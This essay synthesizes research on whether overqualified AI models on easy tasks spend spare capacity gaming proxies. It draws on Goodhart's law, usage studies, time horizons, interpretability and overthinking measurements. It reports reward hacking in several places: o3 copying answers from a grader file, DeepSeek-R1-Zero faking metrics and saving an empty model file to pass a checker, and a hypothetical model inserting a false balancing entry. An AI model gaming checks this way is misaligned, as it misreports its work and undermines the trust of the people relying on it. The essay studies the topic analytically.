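# Highly capable AI systems on easy tasks: does spare capacity go into exploiting proxies?

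## The question and the argument behind it

Developers train and test AI systems with scores, such as the share of tests a program passes or the rating a user gives an answer. These scores are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for what people want. Some systems raise the score without doing what it stands for, and since late 2024 researchers have published many examples from language models that reason at length and use tools. One worry is that a system that needs only a fraction of its ability for an easy task might use the rest to exploit the proxy.

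Suppose a small firm asks one of the most capable AI models on the market to reconcile forty invoices by matching each one to a payment in the bank record and listing whatever fails to match. The model can do this in a few minutes. A checker then scores the work only by comparing the totals in the finished ledger with those in the bank statement.

The model might match the forty invoices, hand over the list and stop. It might match them and then keep working, perhaps by rechecking every match again and again or tidying the ledger's layout. Or it might skip the matching and enter a balancing figure to make the totals agree. If the books really balance, the checker gives all three results the same mark.

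AI models are already used for this sort of work. In *Reconcile transactions across your accounts*, Anthropic advises Claude users on how to do it and suggests giving Claude several months of records at once. But accounting in general is still hard for AI models. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 160 tasks written by accountants and bookkeepers, and the best model scored 56.4% on the main measure. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on building balance sheets from bundles of invoices, statements and contracts, and no model got more than 46% exactly right. So for the forty-invoice task to be easy, it has to be simple matching, with clean documents, one currency and a reference number on every payment.

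The same experiments indicate how much a check on totals can miss. In one set of runs, 52% of the journal entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. These look like honest mistakes, because an instruction to cite more carefully cut the rate by only 1.4 percentage points, and Tumpati and colleagues attribute the errors to trouble telling similar documents apart.

### Terms

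*Proxy exploitation* means raising a proxy without achieving what it stands for, and the balancing figure is a simple case. Many papers call it reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses that term only for exploits aimed at the scoring mechanism, and uses "specification gaming" more broadly for following an instruction literally while missing its purpose. The *honest route* is doing the task as intended, which here means making forty matches one by one.

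A system is *overqualified* when its ability on a kind of task is well above what the task in hand requires. *Spare capacity* is the computation, time and skill it has left at run time (when it is working rather than being trained) after doing what the task needs. A system is *stretched* when it works at or near the limit of what it can do reliably. These terms describe a system on a particular task, since one model can be overqualified for the invoices and stretched by the audit of a multinational.

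What a system does with spare capacity depends partly on how it chooses between options. A *maximiser* always prefers the option with the highest expected score. A *satisficer* accepts the first option it finds that reaches a set level. Suppose the model has matched all forty invoices and puts the chance of an error at one in a thousand. If checking carries no penalty, a maximiser still has a reason to check again, and it may always have one because its certainty never reaches 100%. This repeated checking is called *over-verification*. A satisficer with its level set at 99% hands over the list. But satisficing doesn't guarantee honesty. If the level is only that the checker passes, the balancing figure meets it as well as the real matches do.

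Spare capacity is easy to confuse with slack, a word that writers on AI use in more than one sense. Carlsmith's *On "slack" in training* uses it for the degree to which training tolerates behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. Slack in this sense is a property of a system's training, whereas spare capacity depends on the task the system is doing now. The forum post *Aligned AI Needs Slack* uses the word for a wide range of acceptable outcomes, on the grounds that an AI that is indifferent among many states of the world would have no incentive to trick its makers. A commenter replied that it would have no incentive to avoid tricking them either, since an agent that values every possible outcome equally will do whatever its tie-breaking rule picks.

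Spare capacity, slack in training and a choice of acceptable answers can each occur without the others. For example, a developer could train a model with no tolerance for any lost point and then use it to process invoices. The model would have a great deal of spare capacity, but no slack in its training and only one acceptable answer per invoice.

### Goodhart's law

The reason to expect a gap between score and purpose is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. In its popular form, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of a university department that counts publications. At first, aiming for more papers produces more research. But time is limited, and eventually the department floods journals with variations of the same paper,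 so the count rises while the research gets worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same pattern in AI training, in which optimizing the proxy helps the true objective up to a point and then harms it.

Neth illustrates this with a small model from a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Two things matter, *x* and *y*, and the true value of a situation is *x* + *y*. Resources are finite, so 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> cannot exceed 20. The best reachable state has both at about 3.32, for a total value of about 6.64. An optimiser whose proxy is *x* alone pushes *x* to about 4.25 and lets *y* fall to zero, so the total value is about 4.25. That is a loss if both started at 3, with a total of 6, but a small gain if both started at 2, with a total of 4. The general theorem is that maximising a proxy of this kind eventually drives everything it leaves out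 to the lowest possible level.

The theorem assumes that the proxy always has room to rise, and that raising it to the limit uses up resources that the neglected things need. Easy tasks may not meet these conditions. Once the forty totals agree, the checker's score is *saturated*, meaning it cannot go any higher. A model with spare capacity also has enough resources to both match the invoices and satisfy the checker. The result holds only in the long run, as Neth points out, and a job of a few minutes may end well before the curve turns down. Goodhart's law therefore makes proxy exploitation possible on easy tasks, but some further cause is needed to make it likely.

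### The argument and its rivals

No published work seems to set out in full the case for expecting it. The pieces are scattered, and assembled they come to four premises:

1. People often give capable systems tasks far below their ability.
2. Such tasks leave the systems with capacity they could use.
3. Something moves the systems to use it after the task is done.
4. What they then do raises a proxy at the expense of the goal.

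The conclusion is that proxy exploitation is to be expected when overqualified systems do easy work. In the invoice case, suppose one supplier has overcharged by £12. An honest reconciliation leaves the totals £12 apart, so the checker fails it. The model has done what the firm wanted, including noting the overcharge, but it has plenty of time left and uses it to alter entries until the totals agree.

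Tumpati and colleagues found a result that resembles the last step. They showed each model the difference between the balance sheet it had reported and the one its own entries implied, then allowed one revision. This feedback raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points, but it made the smaller models 13 to 52 points worse at identifying contradictions between the source documents, an ability the totals do not measure. The task was hard for all the models, so the result supports premise 4 as a general possibility but provides little evidence about spare capacity.

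One rival view denies premise 1 and holds that capable systems are always stretched. On this view, people save expensive models for work that needs them, and if forty invoices become trivial, the firm will send four thousand. Premise 2 mostly depends on premise 1, although an operator could remove the surplus by capping the budget at what the job needs. Effort already varies with the job to some extent. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the number of tokens (units of text) that go into an output rises with the estimated value of the work.

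Another rival view denies premise 3, holding that the system stops when the task is done. But models do not always stop when they should. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents questions to answer, a budget of eight actions, and a search tool that the experimenters could make fail. The models called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them when left alone, though it got 114 right when the experimenters made it answer there.

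These agents lost correct answers by carrying on, so continuing was a poor way to raise a score. An agent can keep working out of habit or because its instructions don't specify when to stop, so evidence that it keeps working supports premise 3 but not premise 4. The evidence for premise 3 is also imperfect, because these agents were stuck on an unfinished task rather than continuing after they had finished one.

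Another objection is to the argument's conclusion, not its premises. On this view, a system cheats when the honest route is long or beyond its ability, so exploitation should be least common on easy tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-Puzzle at five levels of difficulty with exploits available, and for most models and games the rate of exploitation rose with difficulty. Thaman made the honest work harder without changing the available exploits, and exploitation rose in all thirteen models he tested.

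The forum post *We need to RL less* applies the idea to training. Its author puts the blame on reinforcement learning (training by reward) with tasks at the edge of a model's competence, and cites *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, for the claim that models spend much of their training on problems they usually fail. The post also quotes a comparison between an overqualified model and a child too clever for school, who never has to strain for grades and so has room to develop in other ways. If that is right, training on tasks a model finds easy protects against exploitation. The support is mostly anecdote and analogy, but the prediction is clear and is the opposite of the four-premise argument's. Someone who holds this view can accept that all four premises are true of a particular system at a particular time, but still deny that easy tasks are where to expect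 trouble.

### Spending effort and saving it

A system can go wrong on an easy task in two ways. It may do the task and then spend surplus effort on the proxy, as with the £12, or it may use its skill to avoid the task, as with the balancing figure. The four premises concern only surplus effort, but in most of the vivid examples of capable models cheating on manageable work, the model is saving effort.

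Thaman describes a clear case in which OpenAI's o3 had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte service log. The honest route takes about eight tool calls. The model listed the task folder's contents, found a file meant for the grader that contained the answers, and copied them out in two calls. When Thaman removed access to that file, the same model did the job honestly, so it could do the work all along. In a typical reasoning trace for this kind of exploit, a model calls the shortcut "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs".

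His other worked example resembles the invoice one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a small machine-learning model in five steps. It read the script that would check its submission and saw that the script looked only for three numbers and the existence of a model file. It made up plausible numbers, saved an empty file and passed. Its reasoning mentioned time constraints, which suggests that it treated its capacity as limited, whether or not it was.

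Models show the pattern even on very small, easy tasks. In *Absent Supervisor*, one of the tests in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent crosses a grid where a shorter path leads through a hazardous region. Every model took the shorter path, whether or not a supervisor was present, and gained visible reward by doing less. GPT-5-mini collected 28.09 points of visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score that reflects safety.

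In each of these cases, the system used less effort than the honest route would have taken and left any spare capacity unused, so "too much ability, too little to do" does not describe them. A reader can usually tell surplus effort from saved effort in a log of the run. With surplus effort, the system finishes the task and then does further work on the score, using more effort in total than the honest route requires. With saved effort, it leaves the task unfinished and uses less. The two patterns also respond differently to changes in the job. A larger budget leaves more spare effort for work on the score but weakens the reason to save effort, while a longer honest route makes the shortcut save more effort and leaves less of a fixed budget unused.

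## Whether capable systems are given easy work or kept stretched

The first of the four premises is that people often give capable systems tasks far below their ability. A steady supply of easy tasks would be enough to refute the rival view that such systems are always stretched. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, because only they can sample millions of conversations.

### What people ask for

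Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) and classified them automatically. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of the conversations, while programming accounted for 4.2% of messages. Over the last year of the sample, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. The study didn't measure difficulty and predates every current model, but looking up a fact or polishing an email doesn't require a system that can write software for hours.

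Anthropic has tried to measure task difficulty more directly. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) covers a million conversations from Claude.ai, the company's consumer product, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples come from one week in November 2025. The researchers had Claude read the anonymised transcripts and estimate how long a competent professional would need for each task without AI, whether the user could have done it alone, and whether Claude had succeeded.

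Computing and mathematics made up a third of the Claude.ai conversations and nearly half of the API traffic. Office and administrative work made up 13% of the API traffic, up three percentage points since August. About 0.24% of API records concerned building and maintaining systems to process invoices, and 0.23% concerned sorting emails into preset categories. In a sample of a million records, each of these shares is more than 2,000 records.

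Claude estimated that a professional would need 3.1 hours for the average Claude.ai task and 1.7 hours for the average API task. Users could have done 88% of the Claude.ai tasks themselves.

Most of the tasks can be short and undemanding even when the average is about three hours. For example, nine tasks of 20 minutes and one of 28 hours average 3.1 hours.

The success rates seem to favour the rival view, since Claude judged that it had succeeded at only 67% of the Claude.ai tasks and 49% of the API ones. A system that fails this often may not have much ability to spare. But difficulty explains only part of the failure. Success on Claude.ai was 70% for requests that took less than a high-school education to understand and 66% for college-level ones. In the API data, it fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, so Claude failed at many short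 tasks too. Some of the API verdicts may be unreliable because each record holds one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. Appel and colleagues claim only that their measures are directionally accurate.

The next sample, from February 2026, is a rough test of whether people hand over harder work as models improve, because Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, since the previous sample. Tasks on Claude.ai instead became slightly easier. Anthropic (2026) found more simple questions about things like sports results and the weather, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reports an average human time per task of 183.77 minutes, about two minutes less than in November.

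This drop reflects who was using Claude as well as what each person wanted. Coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, and an advertising campaign around the Super Bowl had brought in many new users. People who had used Claude for at least six months brought work that required more education, and they succeeded 73.1% of the time, compared with 66.7% for newer users. So individual users may well set harder tasks as they gain experience, while the average does not rise because new users keep arriving with easy ones.

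By June, Anthropic was also sorting conversations by what they produced. In its chat product and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, 17% of conversations produced explanations, 15% produced documents and reports, and 11% produced guidance. Among work conversations, a typical explanation took about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, and building an app took more than three times as many.

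### A 20-minute task and a three-hour horizon

Claude's estimates of human time can be compared with a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) with a success rate of 50%. METR also reports horizons at 80%, which are more relevant when someone wants to rely on the work.

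In May 2026, the reported 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 186 minutes. A 20-minute task is about 11% of that, but this doesn't mean that 89% of the model's capacity is free during the task.

The horizon measures how long people take, not how much computation the model uses. METR times people on a set of tasks, records which ones the model completes, and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each length. If *h* is the 80% horizon, the curve for a task of length *t* can be written as

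*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + ¼ (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take *β* = 1 for illustration. The 20-minute task then has a 97% chance of success. With *β* = 0.5 the chance is 92%, although the ratio is still 11%. The ratio also depends on the success rate chosen. With *β* = 1, the curve crosses 50% at 12.4 hours, and the same task becomes less than 3% of the horizon without any change in the model or the work.

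So the comparison gives a rough idea of how reliable a model will be, but not of how many tokens it will need or how much of its budget will be left. Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, because a 20-minute job can depend on one step that the model cannot do, while a week of routine coding may contain no such step.

The kind of work matters even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal AI use. He finds that the systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. He also gives a somewhat longer METR horizon for Mythos Preview.

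| 80% horizon | Length | A 20-minute task as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, as reported in May 2026 | 3 h 6 min | 11% |
| The same model, as given by Naam | 4 h | 8% |
| AI systems on real work at OpenAI, with Naam's adjustment | 16 min | 125% |
| AI systems on real work at Google | 9 min | 222% |

Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Dividing 3 hours 6 minutes by ten gives about 19 minutes, which is close to the OpenAI figure. But Naam also compares the company data with the longer horizons that forecasters project for newer models, and finds gaps of 33 and 41 times, which are too large for expertise alone to explain. He attributes much of the rest to benchmarks that favour tasks that can be automatically graded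 as right or wrong.

METR has since extended its tests, publishing new evaluations in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal is relaying another outlet's account and gives no success rate, so the figure can't simply replace the horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Taken at face value, it would make a 20-minute task less than 1% of the horizon.

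Matching the forty clean invoices in the opening example is much closer to METR's tasks than to research at Google, because the job is well specified and someone can check every match. A long time horizon is good evidence that a model is overqualified for that kind of work, but much weaker evidence that it is overqualified for a 20-minute change to a large, badly documented codebase.

### The case that capable systems are always stretched

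People who depend on AI for difficult work hand over longer jobs as models improve. Anthropic notes that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out on its own. In one case, Anthropic says, Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Users will bring more work of this kind to a model that can do it, so they may put new ability to use as fast as it appears.

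OpenAI's researchers seem to be keeping their agents stretched. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the company's latest figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The work agents did for each researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent days per day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. The median researcher's use cost about $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. An organisation that spends this much has a reason to give its agents demanding work.

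Much of that work is still close to their limit. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. By November, agents were completing 35% of tasks in this range on their own, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the figure had doubled from 23% to 46%. These rates depend partly on which tasks researchers delegate, and OpenAI warns that this may have changed as the models improved. If researchers add harder tasks whenever the old ones become easy, the models can improve a great deal and still be stretched.

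Ordinary professional work also seems harder for these systems than their benchmark scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR found a similar weakness in judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

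A system can be overqualified for part of a job without being overqualified for all of it. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Similarly, a model might match invoices easily and still struggle to judge whether an unusual payment needs a phone call. Its spare capacity would then be in the part of the job that is easiest to check, which is also the part a proxy is most likely to measure.

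Another argument is that even if easy work is common, the systems that matter most will be given hard work. In a 2024 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training Powerful AI*, Gillen and Barnett argue that developers will want AI that can do hard and valuable things such as novel science. Such research involves long chains of steps and obstacles that nobody can list in advance. A system that does it reliably must keep finding ways around those obstacles, and they see that ability as the main danger. On this view, we learn little about the systems that could cause a catastrophe by studying a chatbot that can easily handle a recipe request.

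That is a good reason for safety researchers to study hard tasks, but it doesn't show that capable systems are always stretched. A laboratory can use the same model to do novel science and to summarize the results. OpenAI's researchers already have agents answer technical questions and monitor training runs, and the agents succeed at most of these tasks.

Gillen and Barnett's argument does expose a weakness in the quick objection to the "always stretched" view that every hard project contains easy steps. A mathematical proof that takes 11 days includes many lemmas that are trivial for the model, but when the model finishes one, it can spend its time and computation on the next step. An easy step within a hard project therefore need not leave a surplus the way a self-contained easy task does. So the first premise holds only if people set easy tasks that end, such as reconciling forty invoices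 and returning the list.

### Cheaper models for easy work

Cost might also remove spare capacity, because a firm that pays for every token has little reason to use the most expensive model for work a cheaper one can do. The firm can choose the model itself or use a router, a program that estimates how hard each request is and sends it to the cheapest model likely to succeed.

Routing gives the invoices to a less capable model, which narrows the gap between the model's ability and the difficulty of the task. The invoices are as easy as before, so this differs from the claim that systems are always stretched by hard work. A model that can only just manage the matching has less skill to spare, and a tight budget leaves it less time to use that skill.

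Drexler makes a broader argument of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that strong optimisation, which people often see as the source of an AI's excesses, can constrain a system, provided that the task has limits in time, space and scope and the objective penalises resource use and side effects. Activity that doesn't contribute to the task then lowers the score, and harder optimisation removes more of it. A reconciliation system built this way would match the invoices and stop, because every further check would lower its score.

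Both conditions matter. If the objective is only the checker's verdict minus a penalty for computation, the solution to the invoice task that takes the least computation is to enter a false balancing figure, a shortcut much like the one o3 took in Thaman's experiment. The penalty discourages surplus effort, but it makes effort-saving shortcuts more attractive unless the objective also penalises the false entry. Most general-purpose models also don't fit Drexler's description well, because their developers train them for a very wide range of tasks and sell the same model for all of them.

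People match models to tasks, but only loosely. Anthropic sells Claude in several classes, of which Opus was the most capable in the February data. Among paying Claude.ai users, Opus accounted for 51% of all use, 55% of computing and mathematical tasks, and 45% of educational ones. Users of all kinds chose it more often for higher-paid work. Its share rose by 1.5 percentage points for each extra $10 an hour, and by 2.8 points among API customers. Businesses that run Claude automatically have more reason to switch between models, whereas a subscriber pays no more to send a simple question to the best one, at least until reaching a usage limit.

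The educational figure is the most direct evidence against "always". One reason Anthropic offers for the lower share is that most educational tasks may already be fairly easy for Sonnet, its mid-range model. If so, paying users were sending nearly half of this work to a stronger model than the work needed.

In the June data, Opus served only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, against 54% of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This suggests that most casual requests don't go to the top model. The February share was 51%, but it covered only paying users, so the difference doesn't show that subscribers had switched to cheaper models. On a popular service, 10% is still a large number of conversations, although Anthropic doesn't report how many of them were easy.

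The price of work is also a crude guide to its difficulty. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A firm that reserves its best model for valuable work will therefore give it some tasks that are valuable but simple. Even a cheaper model may be more capable than a task requires. Sending forty invoices to Sonnet instead of Opus narrows the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, but the gap is still wide if Sonnet can write working software.

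### Average tasks, hardest tasks and training

Capable systems are not always stretched in everyday use. The developers' own studies include many recipes, explanations and edited emails, and some of this work goes to the strongest models on sale. Premise 1 makes the more modest claim that people *often* give capable systems tasks far below their ability, which is probably true. Nobody has measured how often, because none of the usage studies compares each task with the ability of the model that received it. Cases where a strong model gets an easy, checkable task with clear instructions might make up a much smaller share of use than the number of trivial-looking requests suggests.

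The rival view, that people keep capable models stretched, holds up well for the hardest tasks. Researchers and programmers keep asking for more, and their agents still fail often. But the average task doesn't necessarily get harder when the hardest ones do. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average Claude.ai task became slightly shorter by Claude's estimate, while METR's time horizons were doubling every few months. If the average user's needs stay modest as the best models improve, ordinary requests will fall further below what those models can do, even if a minority of users give them increasingly difficult work.

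Models are also almost always stretched during training, because developers tend to choose tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where the reward mechanism works best. A model may therefore form its habits on problems it often fails, but after deployment spend much of its time on problems it can solve immediately.

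## What spare capacity is, and whether models stop when they have the answer

A model that can match forty invoices in a few minutes might have spare capacity in four places: the computation behind each token, the number of tokens it uses to reason, its tool calls, and other agents working alongside it. Premise 2 is that easy tasks leave some of this capacity unused, and premise 3 is that something moves the model to use it. Researchers can test premise 2, and part of premise 3, by looking at what models do once they have an answer.

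### Where capacity can be left over

Computation per token is the least flexible of the four. A standard language model writes one token at a time, and every token passes through all the layers of the network. The network therefore does about as much work to finish a common word as to produce the answer to a hard sum. The model can't skip this computation or save it for later. If the next token is easy, the surplus is in layers that contribute little to the prediction.

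A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, has far more control over how many tokens it writes. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, including a marker that ends the reasoning and begins the answer. The reasoning stops when the model picks that marker or reaches a cap set by the developer or customer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that reasoning models improve on the models they are built from by writing more, not by computing more deeply for each token.

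Tool calls work similarly. An agent chooses whether to open another file or run another search, up to the operator's limit. People usually decide how many agents run in parallel, as the OpenAI researchers who ran four or more at once did, although some products let a model start other agents itself. So once the invoices are done, the model can choose to do more reasoning and make more tool calls, but it needs permission to start other agents.

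### A second task during a copying task

Interpretability, the study of a network's internal activity, provides some evidence that models have unused capacity in the computation they do for each token. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then compared the network's activity during the sentence with the pattern that represents that word.

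The pattern appeared in certain layers, and was weaker but still above baseline when he told the model not to think about the word. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. The basic result held in every model he tested, weak or strong. According to *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, the models wrote out the same sentence either way, so the extra activity doesn't seem to have disturbed the copying.

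Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, went further and gave the model arithmetic to do. For each token in the model's vocabulary, their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the pattern of activity that, averaged over a thousand varied prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Applying the lens to a network gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to use but may never write.

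They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall. When they also told it to think about citrus fruits, "orange" topped the lens's list in a range of layers partway through the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine", then "seven" in later layers. In the last few layers, it showed the rest of "crookedly". The model had done a two-step calculation while copying, and none of it appeared in the text.

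The researchers repeated such trials with an instruction to ignore the concept and with no instruction. With no instruction, the concept almost never appeared. When the model was told to ignore the concept, it appeared sometimes, but much less than when the model was told to focus on it. Larger models tended to focus better. The test was lenient, since a trial on a concept or a sum counted as a success if the target topped the list at any layer and any point in the sentence.

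Other experiments by the same team suggest why copying leaves spare capacity. The patterns the lens finds work like a small shared workspace, with about 25 active at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. When the team suppressed the ten strongest patterns at each position, Sonnet 4.5 could still judge the sentiment of a text and pull answers out of a passage. But when they did this across the widest range of layers, its accuracy on questions that require linking two facts fell to near zero. Simple tasks apparently make little use of the workspace. Copying was not one of the fourteen tasks they tested, but it probably belongs with the simple ones.

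This supports premise 2 on a very small scale, because an easy writing task left spare capacity for at least one more small computation. It doesn't show how much spare capacity there was. To measure that, someone would have to keep adding computations until the model could no longer copy correctly.

The evidence for premise 3 is weaker, since the models were told to use their spare capacity. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude *can* activate concepts and computations unrelated to its output. That is a claim about ability, and the trials without an instruction give no sign that Claude does this habitually. But those trials tested for only one chosen concept, so they can't rule out other unprompted activity.

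The number of layers also limits how many steps a model can take before it must produce a token, because the workspace develops over a single pass through the network (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). A model can get around this limit by writing its reasoning out, so a large surplus is more likely to show up in written reasoning, where researchers can measure it.

### Finding the point where the answer is settled

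Researchers call it *overthinking* when a model goes on reasoning after it has what it needs. The usual way to measure it is to cut the reasoning short and see what the model would have answered. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, give a particularly clear version of the method:

1. Let the model reason about a question to the end, and save the text.
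2. Divide the text into steps averaging about 256 tokens.
3. At each step, give the model only the reasoning up to that point and make it answer immediately, sixteen times.
4. Record the share of correct answers at each cut, and find the earliest cut where this share is highest.

Call that cut *k*\* and the end of the text *n*. If *L*(*k*) is the number of tokens up to cut *k*, and *P*(*k*) is the share of correct answers there, then

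surplus share = 1 − *L*(*k*\*) / *L*(*n*)

accuracy lost = *P*(*k*\*) − *P*(*n*)

For example, suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and its accuracy peaks at 95% after 300 tokens but is 93% at the end. The surplus share is 70%, and the model has lost two percentage points of accuracy.

Guan and colleagues estimated the average surplus at 64.3% of reasoning tokens across six open models and four groups of problems. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found a lower figure for five open models, with 41–52% of the tokens coming after the model had reached its final answer.

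The definitions explain some of the difference. Min and colleagues looked for the point where the model reached the answer it would eventually give, whether right or wrong. Guan and colleagues looked for the point where accuracy peaked. If the model never gets a question right, its accuracy is zero wherever the reasoning is cut off, so the earliest peak is at the beginning and all the reasoning counts as surplus. The range of 41–52% is therefore the safer estimate of how long models continue after settling on an answer.

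The results for each group of problems are more useful for premise 2:

| Problems | Tokens after accuracy peaks | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.9 points |

MATH500 is the easiest of these for current reasoning models. Three of the models Min and colleagues tested scored 90–94% on it, compared with 50–83% on the 2024 AIME. It also has the largest surplus, which reached 92% in one of the models Guan and colleagues tested. Between the two sets of mathematics problems, the surplus was larger on the easier one.

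Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, asked how much reasoning a model could skip if it always stopped at the best point. They took Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, and inserted the stop marker after each sentence of its reasoning. They then used the correct answers to pick the best stopping point. This "oracle" stopping cut reasoning tokens by 54% on mathematics and by 89% on a test of tool use. It also raised average accuracy by 8%.

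The tool-use test is closer to office work than competition mathematics is, because the model has to choose the right function and fill in its inputs. On that test, the model could have answered correctly after about a ninth of its usual reasoning. But no real system has the answer key, so these figures measure how much a perfect stopping rule could save rather than what a model could manage on its own.

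Song and colleagues also tested a method that skips the reasoning stage. The same model's accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 92.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but from 95.3% to 56.4% on MATH500 and from 77.1% to 3.3% on the 2024 AIME. The model could still work through some steps in the answer itself, so this is not quite a test of answering without reasoning. Still, performance on the grade-school problems depended little on the reasoning stage, which was essential for the AIME.

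Nearly all these measurements come from open models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters in the studies above. The method requires the full text of the reasoning and a way to interrupt it, which commercial services seldom provide. The best commercial models are much more capable, and their developers may have trained them to stop sooner. One hint that training matters is that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had an average surplus of 41.1%, while the other five models in that comparison ranged from about 65% to 74%.

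### Whether continuing loses correct answers

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish *verbose* overthinking, where surplus reasoning only wastes tokens, from *harmful* overthinking, where it makes the answer worse. They found that stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average across five models that reason about images as well as text.

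In an example from Song and colleagues, a model was asked how many values an arithmetic expression can take. It correctly worked out that there were four, but then decided to check all fourteen ways of arranging the expression and answered fourteen.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, argue that such losses are real but rare, at least in mathematics. They found 379 places in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning where it already had a correct answer, choosing them without looking at how the reasoning ended. They let the model continue four times from each place, and it lost 3.6 points of accuracy on average. It kept the correct answer every time from 348 of the places, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

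Long reasoning can look worse than it is. Researchers often plot accuracy against the number of tokens used, counting only the attempts still running at each length. Attempts at easy problems finish early and are usually correct, so the attempts left at the end are mostly on hard problems. Measured accuracy can then fall as length increases, even if no single answer gets worse.

Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. Between two lengths, the change in accuracy among attempts still running equals the change within the attempts that continue to the longer length, plus the change caused by the others dropping out. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The attempts that continued improved by 8.5 points, but the loss of those that finished early subtracted 16.8.

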